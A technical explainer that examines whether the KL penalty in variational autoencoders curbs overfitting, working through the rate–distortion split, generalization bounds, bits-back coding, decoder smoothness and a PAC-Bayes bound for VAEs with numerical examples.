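# Does the KL Penalty on Latent Codes Make Variational Autoencoders Generalize?

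## What the KL penalty measures, and what it means for a model to generalize

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to compress data, such as images, into short lists of numbers and to rebuild the data from those lists. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it. People use VAEs to get compressed descriptions of data and to generate new data. Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first measures how badly the model rebuilds its inputs. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the compressed descriptions differ from a fixed reference distribution.

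Many authors credit the penalty with preventing overfitting, in which a model performs well on the training data but not on new data. Kingma and Welling already did so when they found that adding superfluous dimensions to the code did no harm. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, describes the VAE as an autoencoder with extra regularization against overfitting. To judge such claims, one has to know what the penalty measures and which kind of performance should carry over to new data. Authors differ on which kind should carry over, even though they use the same terms.

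### The loss

The encoder is a network that takes an input x and outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x). A latent code z is a vector of, say, ten numbers. In the standard design, each number has its own Gaussian distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the encoder outputs. The model draws a code from q(z|x) and passes it to the decoder, a second network, which outputs a distribution p(x|z) over possible data. To generate new data, one draws z from the prior p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and decodes it without using the encoder.

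Training minimizes

D + βR

The distortion D is the average of −ln p(x|z) over inputs and their codes. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, D is the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, up to a scale factor and a constant. The rate R is the average over inputs of the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the prior. The weight β is 1 in the standard VAE. In that case, the loss is also an upper bound on the average negative log-likelihood of the data.

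The KL divergence from one distribution q to another distribution p is an expected log-ratio:

KL(q ‖ p) = average of ln(q(z)/p(z)) over z drawn from q

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is not symmetric (University of Cambridge lecture slides). *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) explains that the divergence is called the "rate" because it is the excess length of a message that transmits the encoder's codes with a coding scheme designed for the prior.

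For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the average has a closed form, which Kingma and Welling derive:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The sum runs over the dimensions of the code. Take one dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Its cost is ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.605 − 1) = 2.31 nats, and ten such dimensions cost 23.1 nats. Only 0.5 of the 2.31 nats comes from the mean. The rest is the price of precision, and each further tenfold reduction of σ adds about 2.3 nats. (In the opposite direction, from the prior to this narrow Gaussian, the divergence is 97.2 nats, so the order matters a great deal.)

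At β = 1, a ten-dimensional code of this kind lowers the total loss only if it reduces the distortion by more than 23.1 nats. At β = 10⁻⁶, its KL penalty adds only 0.000023 to the loss.

### The two parts of the rate

The rate lumps together two quantities that have different effects. To separate them, consider the aggregate distribution q(z), the distribution of codes one gets by encoding inputs drawn at random from the data. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

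ln(q(z|x)/p(z)) = ln(q(z|x)/q(z)) + ln(q(z)/p(z))

Now average both sides over inputs and their codes. The left side becomes the rate. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between input and code, I(x;z), which is how much knowing the code tells about the input. The last term depends on z alone, and z has the distribution q(z) once x has been averaged out, so this term becomes a KL divergence too:

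R = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Neither part can be negative, so the rate is at least as large as the mutual information. When both parts are zero, q(z|x) equals the prior for every input and the code carries no information. This is called posterior collapse.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, worked out this split for a finite training set of N examples and noticed that the mutual information cannot exceed ln N nats. If one example is picked uniformly at random, the uncertainty about which one it was is ln N nats before anyone sees the code. The mutual information is the amount by which seeing the code reduces that uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. For 16,384 images the limit is 9.7 nats, so if a VAE has a rate of 23.1 nats on those images, at least 13.4 nats of it must be mismatch between the aggregate distribution and the prior.

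A made-up example shows the size of each part. Suppose the data consist of 1,024 equally common kinds of image, which differ in ten yes-or-no features, and the encoder maps each feature to one dimension with μ = +1 or −1 and σ = 0.1. The training set has one image of each kind. The rate is 23.1 nats, as before. The codes hardly overlap, so the mutual information is at its maximum of ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats. The other 16.1 nats arise because the codes form 1,024 tight clusters, while the prior is a single round Gaussian.

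Real models behave similarly. Hoffman and Johnson trained VAEs with codes of three sizes on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so the ceiling on the mutual information is 11.0 nats. They computed the rate from the closed form, estimated the aggregate term by sampling, and subtracted to get the mutual information. The distortion below is their total loss minus the rate. All values are in nats per image.

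| Code dimensions | Distortion | Rate | Mutual information | KL from aggregate distribution to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122.2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With ten dimensions, the mutual information is within 0.2 nats of its maximum, so a code nearly always identifies the training image it came from. With two dimensions, it falls 3.8 nats short, which amounts to leaving about 45 candidate images for each code. The two-dimensional model matches the prior almost perfectly but is by far the worst at reconstructing digits.

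A mutual information at the ceiling doesn't prove that the model has memorized its training set. The ceiling depends on the size of the sample (ten times as many images would raise it by 2.3 nats), and an encoder that gives every training image its own narrow code may successfully do the same for new images. But once the mutual information reaches the ceiling, the rate stops tracking the information in the codes. In *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021) saw the mutual information reach this ceiling, ln N, when they lowered β below 1 on a training set of about 16,000 images. They conclude that in this regime the rate is better understood as a constraint on the shape of the aggregate distribution than as a regularizer.

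### Three things called generalization

Bozkurt and colleagues also remark that what counts as generalization in a VAE is "open to interpretation". At least three meanings are in use.

Generalization can mean accurate *reconstruction* of inputs that were not in the training set. We can test this by encoding such an input, decoding it, and measuring the distortion. Bozkurt and colleagues mostly use the term in this sense.

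A model generalizes in the likelihood sense if it assigns high probability to unseen data. The probability it assigns to an input, p(x), is the average of p(x|z) over codes z drawn from the prior. Kingma and Welling had this sense in mind, since they plotted a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A model generalizes in the *sampling* sense if codes drawn from the prior decode to outputs distributed like the data. Lu illustrates overfitting in this sense with an autoencoder that places each training input at its own point on a line and reconstructs all of them perfectly, but decodes the points in between to nonsense.

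For reconstruction and likelihood, the generalization gap is the average loss on unseen data minus the average loss on training data. A model can have a small gap and still have a large loss. For example, a collapsed VAE with a simple decoder can do no better than output the average image for every input, so its reconstruction gap is close to zero but its reconstructions are useless. A large enough β will produce this result on almost any dataset, so a report that the penalty "reduced the gap" should also give the loss.

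Sampling has no loss per example, so researchers compare whole sets of images. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in two sets; lower is better.

A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. The made-up VAE with 1,024 clusters reconstructs images well, including unseen images with the same ten features, because the decoder can distinguish the clusters. But fewer than one in ten million draws from the prior land within two standard deviations of a cluster center in all ten dimensions, so almost every sample comes from a region where the decoder wasn't trained.

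A model can also have high likelihood but produce poor samples, or the reverse. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) mix an excellent model p with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise. The mixture assigns every image at least 0.01 times the probability that p does, so its log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats. This loss is negligible for color images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the differences between models can run to thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images with a little noise added produces convincing samples but assigns very low likelihood to unseen images.

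Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden two-valued variable, with 0.5 nats of mutual information between the variable and the observations, and trained a very flexible VAE on it. The VAE matched the data distribution almost exactly, so its likelihood and samples were about as good as they could be. But its rate was only 0.0002 nats, which means the code carried almost no information about the input. The same architecture, trained toward a target rate of 0.5 nats, matched the data equally well and recovered the hidden variable. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because the training data was effectively unlimited. When the decoder is powerful enough, both solutions are equally good under the standard loss.

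Many current image generators complicate the sampling sense because they are latent diffusion models, in which a VAE compresses the images and a separate diffusion model (a network that turns noise into data step by step) learns to generate the codes. Nobody samples from the VAE's prior in such a system because, according to *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders* (2026), the mismatch between the prior and the aggregate distribution makes direct samples blurry. The usual β is about 10⁻⁶. At that weight, according to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), the encoder's variance becomes negligible and the code is effectively deterministic. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) describes the remaining KL term as "a light regularizer" that keeps the scale of the codes bounded.

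Even with a separate generator, good reconstruction does not imply good samples. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on the codes of each of 13 public VAEs and compared reconstruction with generation on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. VAEs that reconstructed pixels more accurately tended to give worse generated images, with a correlation of about −0.8 between pixel accuracy and generation quality. Their explanation is that accurate reconstruction favors codes that lie far apart, and a diffusion model sometimes produces codes in the gaps. The 13 VAEs also differ in architecture and training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the KL weight. It does mean that a claim about "generation" should state where the codes come from.

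### Generalization bounds, and when they are vacuous

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the loss on unseen data without using any of that data. A typical bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of N training examples, the average loss on unseen data is at most the training loss plus a complexity term.

The simplest version covers a training procedure that picks one model from a list of M candidates, where the list was fixed before anyone saw the data. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the complexity term is

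√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

This comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to all M candidates at once. The inequality limits how far an average of N independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. For N = 16,384 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.0096 with a single candidate, so the training loss is a very good estimate of the expected loss. With a network of one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln M is about 22 million nats. The term is then 26, so the bound is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

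A bound like that is vacuous, meaning it adds nothing to what we already know. Some losses, such as the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian decoder, have no maximum. For these, the sensible comparison is with a trivial model, such as one that always outputs the average image. A vacuous bound isn't evidence against the model, whose actual gap may be tiny, but it gives no reason to believe that the gap is tiny.

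To bring the complexity term below 0.1 with 16,384 examples, ln M must stay under about 325 nats. A KL divergence of 23.1 nats would fit easily, which explains much of the rate's appeal as a measure of complexity. But substituting the rate for ln M requires a proof, because ln M is the log of the number of networks that training could have produced, while the rate describes the codes that one network assigns to its inputs.

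## Why the penalty is in the training objective

The KL term came out of Kingma and Welling's derivation of a tractable way to maximize likelihood, not from adding a precaution to a finished loss, and textbooks still introduce it that way. Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, also derives the term from the likelihood, but adds that it "prevents the model from overfitting to the training data". Lu's textbook makes a similar remark. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the same derivation but defend the term on the grounds that sampling from the prior needs it.

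Two more arguments for the penalty appeal to data compression and to the smoothness of the decoder. All four arguments have some merit, but a claim about overfitting needs an argument about data outside the training set.

### Likelihood

For most models, it is hopeless to compute p(x) directly by averaging p(x|z) over codes from the prior, because nearly all of these codes decode to something unlike x and contribute almost nothing. The encoder helps by proposing codes that do contribute. If we draw codes from q(z|x) instead, we have to reweight them:

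p(x) = average of p(x|z) · p(z)/q(z|x) over z drawn from q(z|x)

Now take the logarithm of both sides. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, so

ln p(x) ≥ average of [ln p(x|z) + ln p(z) − ln q(z|x)] over z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term in the brackets averages to minus the distortion for this input, D(x). The other two average to minus the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the prior, R(x). Hence

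ln p(x) ≥ −D(x) − R(x)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The weight of 1 on the KL term follows from the derivation, because the term comes from the log of the reweighting factor and any other weight would misstate the correction.

Bandeira and colleagues note that the bound is below ln p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule gives for x under this decoder. This follows from writing Bayes' rule as ln p(x) = ln p(x|z) + ln p(z) − ln p(z|x), which holds for every z. Averaging over q(z|x), and adding and subtracting ln q(z|x), gives the bound plus this KL term.

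A one-dimensional model shows the correction at work. Let the prior be a standard Gaussian and let the decoder output a Gaussian with mean z and variance 1. Then p(x) is a Gaussian with variance 2, and at x = 1 the true value of −ln p(x) is 1.516 nats. Three possible encoders give:

| Encoder distribution at x = 1 | D(x) | R(x) | Sum | Excess over 1.516 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior (mean 0.5, variance 0.5) | 1.294 | 0.222 | 1.516 | 0 |
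| Prior (mean 0, variance 1) | 1.919 | 0 | 1.919 | 0.403 |
| Narrow (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1) | 0.924 | 2.308 | 3.232 | 1.716 |

The narrow encoder has the lowest distortion, 0.924 nats. If we dropped the KL term and read that number as a negative log-likelihood, we would overestimate the density the model assigns to x by a factor of 1.8. The error arises because the encoder uses x to choose the code, and the KL term penalizes that advantage.

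This makes the KL term necessary for estimating likelihood, but the inequality holds for each input separately. It gives a lower bound on the training likelihood when applied to training images and on the test likelihood when applied to test images, and the derivation does not connect the two.

A high training likelihood does not protect against overfitting either. On MNIST with black-and-white pixels, a model that assigns probability 1/60,000 to each training image and zero to everything else has an average training loss of ln 60,000 = 11.0 nats, whereas the ten-dimensional VAE that Hoffman and Johnson trained has a loss of about 89. But the first model's loss on any new image is infinite. Maximum likelihood alone therefore favors memorization, and a VAE with a flexible enough decoder can memorize the training images while keeping the KL term small, even when that term has full weight.

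The weight of 1 is also less special than it looks. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) points out that for a Gaussian decoder, changing the weight β amounts to changing the decoder's variance. If the distortion is half the squared error, dividing the whole loss by β gives a standard VAE loss whose decoder has variance β. The paper gives the covariance as 1/β, but the division shows that 1/β is the inverse of the variance. A weight of 10⁻⁶ therefore corresponds to a decoder with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each pixel. The objective is still a likelihood bound, up to a constant, but for a model with very little noise.

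### Sampling

Samples are worse when the prior differs from the aggregate distribution, as in the example with 1,024 clusters, because the decoder then receives codes unlike those it was trained on.

Bandeira and colleagues write that without the KL term, the encoder can give each input a narrow distribution far from all the others, which makes reconstruction easy but leaves a "fractured" code space. The KL term pulls these distributions toward the center and makes them overlap.

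The KL divergence sets a minimum on how much of the prior the codes cover. If practically all codes lie in a region to which the prior assigns probability m, then KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) is at least about ln(1/m), so m is at least about e^(−KL). Hoffman and Johnson's two-dimensional VAE has a divergence of 0.21 nats, so at least 81% of samples from the prior land in any region that holds practically all the codes. Their ten-dimensional VAE has a divergence of 8.35 nats, which lowers the guaranteed share to one sample in 4,200. The real share may be far higher, but the KL divergence doesn't establish that.

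The weakness comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) is an average over codes that the encoder produces, so it heavily penalizes codes where the prior has little mass but only lightly penalizes holes, where the prior has mass and the encoder produces no codes. If the encoder matches the prior on a region holding 10% of the prior's mass and leaves the rest empty, the divergence is only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, even though 90% of samples from the prior fall into a hole. The training loss also does not target this divergence separately. It penalizes the rate, which a model can lower by discarding information about the input while the holes remain.

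Even if the codes seen in training covered the prior's range perfectly, the decoder would have been trained only to reconstruct training examples. A decoder that returns some training image for every code in that range produces clean samples, none of them new. Sampling is therefore a good reason to include the KL penalty, at least when nobody trains a second model to generate the codes, but being able to sample well places no limit on the difference between training loss and test loss.

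### Coding

The compression argument is closer to a claim about generalization, because a short description of the data can be evidence that a model will predict well. The argument relies on a procedure called bits-back coding.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit an image x, and the receiver already has the encoder, the decoder and the prior. The sender could pick a code z, transmit it using a scheme designed for the prior, and then transmit x using a scheme designed for p(x|z). The message would take −ln p(z) − ln p(x|z) nats. This is wasteful because many codes would have worked equally well, and the sender's choice among them carries no information about x.

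Bits-back coding puts that choice to use. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, describe the steps:

1. The sender takes some other bits that are waiting for transmission and uses them as the source of randomness for drawing z from q(z|x). This removes −ln q(z|x) nats from the queue.
2. The sender transmits x using p(x|z), and z using p(z).
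3. The receiver recovers z, then x. Knowing x, the receiver can compute q(z|x) and work out which bits the sender must have used to draw z. Those bits have now arrived too.

The net code length is −ln p(x|z) − ln p(z) + ln q(z|x). Its average over z is D(x) + R(x), the standard VAE loss. The rate R(x) is therefore the average number of nats needed to send z, minus the average number recovered.

The refund also explains how a real number can be sent with a finite net message length. For one dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, sending a code rounded to the nearest 0.001 takes 8.33 nats on average. The refund is 6.02 nats, which leaves the KL penalty of 2.31 nats. Rounding to the nearest 0.0001 instead adds 2.30 nats to both the message and the refund, so the difference stays the same.

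Hinton and van Camp introduced the argument to machine learning in 1993, following an idea that Wallace published in 1990. They applied it to the weights of a neural network and, according to *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023), minimized the encoding length of the weights together with the network's error. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) explains that the weights are noisy and that, if the receiver knows the prior, the number of bits recovered equals the entropy of the weights' distribution. According to *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018), Hinton and Zemel (1994) and Frey and Hinton (1997) then applied the scheme to data instead of weights. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) reports that Frey's implementation handled binary images of 8 by 8 pixels.

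Townsend and colleagues made bits-back coding work for VAEs. They chained the images, so that the compressed form of one image supplied the random bits for the next, and only the first needed a separate supply of about 400 bits. Frey's coder read symbols in the order it had written them, which made chaining awkward and added extra bits for every image, so they replaced it with a stack-like coder that reads the most recently written symbol first. They trained a VAE on the MNIST training set and compressed the test set. Black-and-white digits took 0.19 bits per pixel, equal to the test loss to two decimals, compared with 0.25 for the general-purpose compressor bz2. Grayscale digits took 1.41 bits per pixel, compared with a test loss of 1.39 and 1.42 for bz2. The test loss therefore matched the actual compressed length to within about 1%.

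But the receiver already had the model. The VAE for black-and-white digits has one hidden layer of 100 units in each network and a 40-dimensional code, for a total of about 170,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 5.4 million bits. The compressed test set takes up 1.5 million bits, which saves less than 0.5 million over bz2. If the sender had to transmit the networks too, the total would be about 6.9 million bits, more than three times what bz2 needs.

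This omission decides whether the coding argument covers overfitting. The principle behind it is minimum description length (MDL), which prefers the model that minimizes the length of the model *plus* the length of the data given the model. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the protection against memorizing accidental patterns to the first part. Minimizing only the second part favors overly specific networks that overfit, according to *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*. For a VAE and N training examples, the complete message would be

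(length of the weights) + N · (D + R)

and the training loss contains only the second part. Whatever the decoder's weights store about the training set is free.

The two KL terms are easy to confuse because they have the same formula, but they measure different things. The KL is 2.31 nats for a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and also for one dimension of a code with the same values. Hinton and van Camp's KL measures how much information the network's weights contain about the training set, and the sender transmits this information once. PAC-Bayes theorems also rely on a KL of this kind. The VAE's KL measures how much information the code contains about one image, given a network that is already fixed.

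If the message did include the weights, the bound for a list of M candidate networks would apply, with ln M equal to the length of the weights in nats. At 32 bits per weight, the bound is vacuous for this VAE too (the complexity term is 5.6 with 60,000 training images). A shorter description of the same network would improve it, but Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that variational methods, the descendants of Hinton and van Camp's scheme, compress network weights surprisingly poorly. Incremental coding, in which sender and receiver retrain the model as the data arrive, did much better. Each new batch is unseen data when it is sent, so a short message of this kind is direct evidence of generalization, whereas a low VAE loss on the training set is not.

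### Smoothness

The encoder adds noise to every code, so the decoder has to reconstruct x from a range of nearby codes. If the decoder's output changes quickly across that range, the distortion goes up. Kumar and Poole derived the penalty that this noise imposes on the decoder.

They expand ln p(x|z) to second order around the mean code μ. The linear part vanishes on average because the noise has mean zero. For a Gaussian decoder with variance 1 and mean output g(z), and independent noise in each code dimension, the quadratic part leaves

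average distortion ≈ ½‖x − g(μ)‖² + ½ Σ σⱼ² sⱼ²

up to a constant. Here sⱼ is the length of the jth column of the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the code. It measures how far the output moves per unit change in the jth number of the code.

Steep decoders thus favor small σ, while the KL term favors σ = 1. The best compromise is σⱼ² = β/(β + sⱼ²). Substituting it into the loss removes the noise altogether:

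½‖x − g(μ)‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖² + (β/2) Σ ln(1 + sⱼ²/β)

The remaining objective is that of an ordinary autoencoder with two penalties, one on the size of the codes and one on the steepness of the decoder. These penalties conflict because spreading the codes out lets the decoder be less steep but increases ‖μ‖².

With β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula for σ gives s = 9.95, so the steepness penalty is ½ ln 100 = 2.30 nats. Doubling the steepness adds only 0.69 nats, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the steepness. With β = 10⁻⁶ and the same s, the penalty is about 0.00001, which hardly constrains the steepness.

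The approximation depends on several conditions. Either the noise or the higher derivatives of ln p(x|z) must be small, so the approximation works better when β is small. The decoder's second derivatives must be negligible, and they are zero almost everywhere for networks with piecewise-linear units. The prior and the encoder must be Gaussian, and σ must take its best value for each input, which a real encoder network only approximates.

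People often quote a simpler version, in which the penalty is half the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. This version replaces ln(1 + u) with u, the first term of a series that converges only if the Jacobian's singular values are below √β. In the example with s = 9.95 and β = 1, the simpler version gives 49.5 nats, while the logarithm gives 2.30. The weight β also cancels out, so the simpler version does not show how the penalty depends on β.

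Kumar and Poole compared the noise-free formula with the actual β-VAE loss on 5,000 held-out MNIST images. The two values were close over a wide range of β, and the difference shrank as β fell. They also trained models on 64-by-64 photographs of faces with a version of the formula that needs less compute, and got FID scores close to those of β-VAEs. The experiments support the approximation but don't test whether the penalty narrows the generalization gap, because they used held-out images only to compare two formulas for the same model.

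Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, proved a related result without the second-order approximation. As the decoder's variance goes to zero, the ELBO with the best possible encoder approaches the log-likelihood minus a penalty, which is zero when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal. For two columns at an angle of 60 degrees, the penalty is 0.14 nats. The proof assumes an invertible decoder, with as many code dimensions as data dimensions, so it doesn't cover a VAE that compresses. In the setting it does cover, VAE training adds to maximum likelihood a preference for decoders whose output moves in orthogonal directions when different code dimensions change.

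Both results describe the decoder only at the codes of training inputs. A decoder that is flat around each of these codes and jumps in between has a Jacobian of zero wherever the formula evaluates it, yet it can reproduce only training examples. The second-order expansion doesn't capture the jumps. A smooth decoder may well generalize better in practice, since nearby codes then decode to similar images. Bounding the generalization gap on this basis would require knowing how far unseen inputs lie from training inputs and how steep the decoder is between them.

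### What a small rate does control

Besides the mutual information and the mismatch with the prior, which add up to it, the rate limits how far the codes can spread. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models*, prove that for a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior,

average of ‖μ‖² ≤ 2R

The inequality holds because the KL divergence in each dimension is ½μ² + ½(σ² − ln σ² − 1), and the second term is never negative. Ten dimensions with μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1 have a rate of 23.1 nats, so the inequality allows an average squared length of 46.2, while the actual value is 10. The inequality is loose here because most of the rate comes from the second term, which is large when σ is small. The inequality also assumes that R sums the KL over dimensions. Some programs average over dimensions instead, in which case the right-hand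 side must be multiplied by the number of dimensions.

Yan and colleagues need this result because they generate molecules in two stages. One model learns the distribution of the code means, and a second builds a three-dimensional molecule from a generated mean. They warn against confusing the distribution of the means with the aggregate distribution. The rate is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the aggregate distribution to the prior, but not on the divergence from the distribution of the means. For a finite training set the means are isolated points, so their KL divergence to a Gaussian is infinite, whatever the rate. The rate does still bound the second moment of the means, which enters existing theorems on how accurately a diffusion model can sample. Yan and colleagues describe their theory as motivation and "not guarantees for the trained model", although the inequality for the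 second moment is exact.

They also varied the KL weight with their other auxiliary losses switched off, and measured the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid:

| KL weight | Valid molecules |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 93.4% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 95.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.5% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 95.5% |

A baseline without the KL-regularized codes reached 94.2%. Too large a KL weight made the model fail, while reducing the best weight fifty-fold lowered the score by one percentage point. These results concern sampling with a separate generator for the codes, so they are not evidence about overfitting. The second-moment inequality isn't either, because it holds for any set of inputs being averaged. A small rate on the training set keeps the training codes near the origin, but the codes of new inputs may still lie elsewhere.

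## Computing a generalization bound from the KL of the codes

A PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bound is an upper limit on a randomized predictor's loss on unseen data. It contains a KL divergence where the bound for a list of M networks contains ln M. *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) shows how to make this KL divergence the one in the VAE's loss. The resulting theorem connects the rate to new data, which the claim about overfitting has lacked so far. Unfortunately, the bounds it gives are too large to be informative, and more data does not help.

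### Catoni's bound

Take any collection of predictors, finite or infinite, and a loss that always lies between 0 and C. Before seeing the data, choose a prior distribution π over the predictors and a number λ > 0. After seeing N training examples, choose any other distribution ρ, and make each prediction with a predictor drawn from ρ. Catoni's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once:

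unseen loss ≤ training loss + (KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λC²/(8N)

Both losses are averages over predictors drawn from ρ. If π is uniform over M predictors and ρ always picks the same one, the KL divergence is ln M, and the best λ recovers the bound for a list of M candidates. In general, with the best λ for a given KL, the last two terms sum to C√((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2N)). With C = 1, N = 16,384, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 23.1 nats, they add only 0.028 to the bound.

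Hoeffding's inequality doesn't prove this directly, because ρ depends on the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a short proof that starts from the prior instead. Let a predictor's gap G be its unseen loss minus its training loss. For a predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that e^(λG), averaged over possible training sets, is at most e^(λ²C²/(8N)). The prior π is also fixed in advance, so the same limit holds if we also average over predictors drawn from it.

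The next step, called a change of measure, moves from π to ρ. For any function h of the predictor,

ln(average of e^h over π) ≥ (average of h over ρ) − KL(ρ ‖ π)

The same derivation works for any h. The ELBO is the special case in which the predictors are codes and h is ln p(x|z), and here h is λG. The left side does not involve ρ, so the inequality holds for all ρ simultaneously, including one chosen after looking at the data, with the KL divergence as the penalty for choosing ρ freely.

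We still need to replace an average over training sets with a statement about the one training set we have. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. This contributes the ln(1/δ) term, and rearranging gives the bound.

The proof requires λ to be fixed before the data are seen. Alquier shows that one can still try every value on a list of k values drawn up in advance, and keep the best, by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). This usually loosens the bound only slightly.

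### Treating the code as the predictor

In most applications to neural networks, the predictors are the networks themselves, so the KL divergence is between distributions over their weights and is not the VAE's rate.

Mbacke and colleagues hold the decoder g fixed and treat each code z as a predictor. Its prediction is the decoded image g(z), and its loss on an input x is the distance ‖x − g(z)‖, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The prior over predictors is then the VAE's prior p(z).

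Catoni's bound does not cover a working VAE, because it allows only one ρ for all inputs, and a VAE that uses one code distribution for every input has collapsed. A working encoder assigns a separate q(z|x) to each input, including unseen inputs, so a bound for VAEs has to cover code distributions that did not contribute to the training loss.

The proof first deals with the training inputs. It draws N codes from the prior, one for each training example, and applies the change of measure to each of them. The KL divergences add up, which gives

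average of ‖x − g(z)‖ over unseen x and *training* codes z ≤ training loss + (sum of KLs + ln(1/δ))/λ + λΔ²/(8N)

where Δ is the diameter of the data space, the largest distance between two possible inputs. The left side is not yet a reconstruction error. It takes the code of some training image, decodes it, and compares the result with an unrelated new image, for example a reconstructed 3 with a new 7. It will be large for any VAE that reconstructs well, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

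To get from there to reconstruction, one has to replace the training code by the new image's own code. This is where the proof needs continuity: similar inputs must have similar code distributions, and similar codes must decode to similar images. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs are never more than K times as far apart as its inputs. Let K₁ be this constant for the encoder, viewed as a map from x to its list of means and standard deviations, and K₂ the constant for the decoder. For Gaussian encoders, the codes of two inputs can be paired so that their average distance is at most K₁ times the distance between the inputs, and decoding stretches this by at most K₂. Swapping one code for the other therefore changes the loss by at most K₁K₂ times the distance between the two images. (An encoder that picks from a finite codebook breaks this assumption, because a tiny change in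 the input can switch the code.)

The result is Theorem 4.3 of the paper. With probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen loss ≤ training loss + (sum of KLs)/λ + K₁K₂Δ + ln(1/δ)/λ + λΔ²/(8N)

The sum of KLs runs over the N examples, so it equals N times the rate. The first two terms on the right are therefore the training loss plus N/λ times the rate, which has the form of the VAE objective with β = N/λ. Setting λ = N gives β = 1. The match is not exact, because most VAEs minimize the squared distance and the theorem uses the distance itself. The term K₁K₂Δ accounts for swapping the codes, ln(1/δ)/λ comes from requiring the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and λΔ²/(8N) comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

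Theorem 4.2, the more general version, replaces K₁K₂Δ with K₁K₂ times the *average* distance between training and unseen inputs, and keeps the exponential average from the proof in place of λΔ²/(8N). Both new terms are smaller, but they depend on the unknown data distribution.

### Calculating the bound for a trained model

The theorem holds for every encoder but only for a decoder fixed in advance, so the N examples in the formula can't be the ones that trained the decoder. In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

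1. Train the VAE on one part of the data and hold out N examples.
2. On the held-out examples, measure the average distance between input and reconstruction, and compute the KL divergences from the closed form. The held-out loss takes the place of the "training loss" in the theorem.
3. Find upper limits on the two Lipschitz constants.
4. Choose λ without looking at the held-out examples, or choose it from a list and pay for the length of the list. The best value is about N√(8R)/Δ, where R is the rate, and the rate on the training data is a legitimate guide to it.

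The third step is the hardest because it needs an upper limit on a Lipschitz constant, and trying many pairs of inputs and recording the steepest change gives only a lower limit. Methods that compute upper limits exist, but they require a lot of computation. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021), a study of the smoothness of VAEs, used one called LipSDP and was limited to fully connected networks for this reason. The alternative is to build networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a preset value. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does this, with constants from 5 to 12 in one comparison on MNIST.

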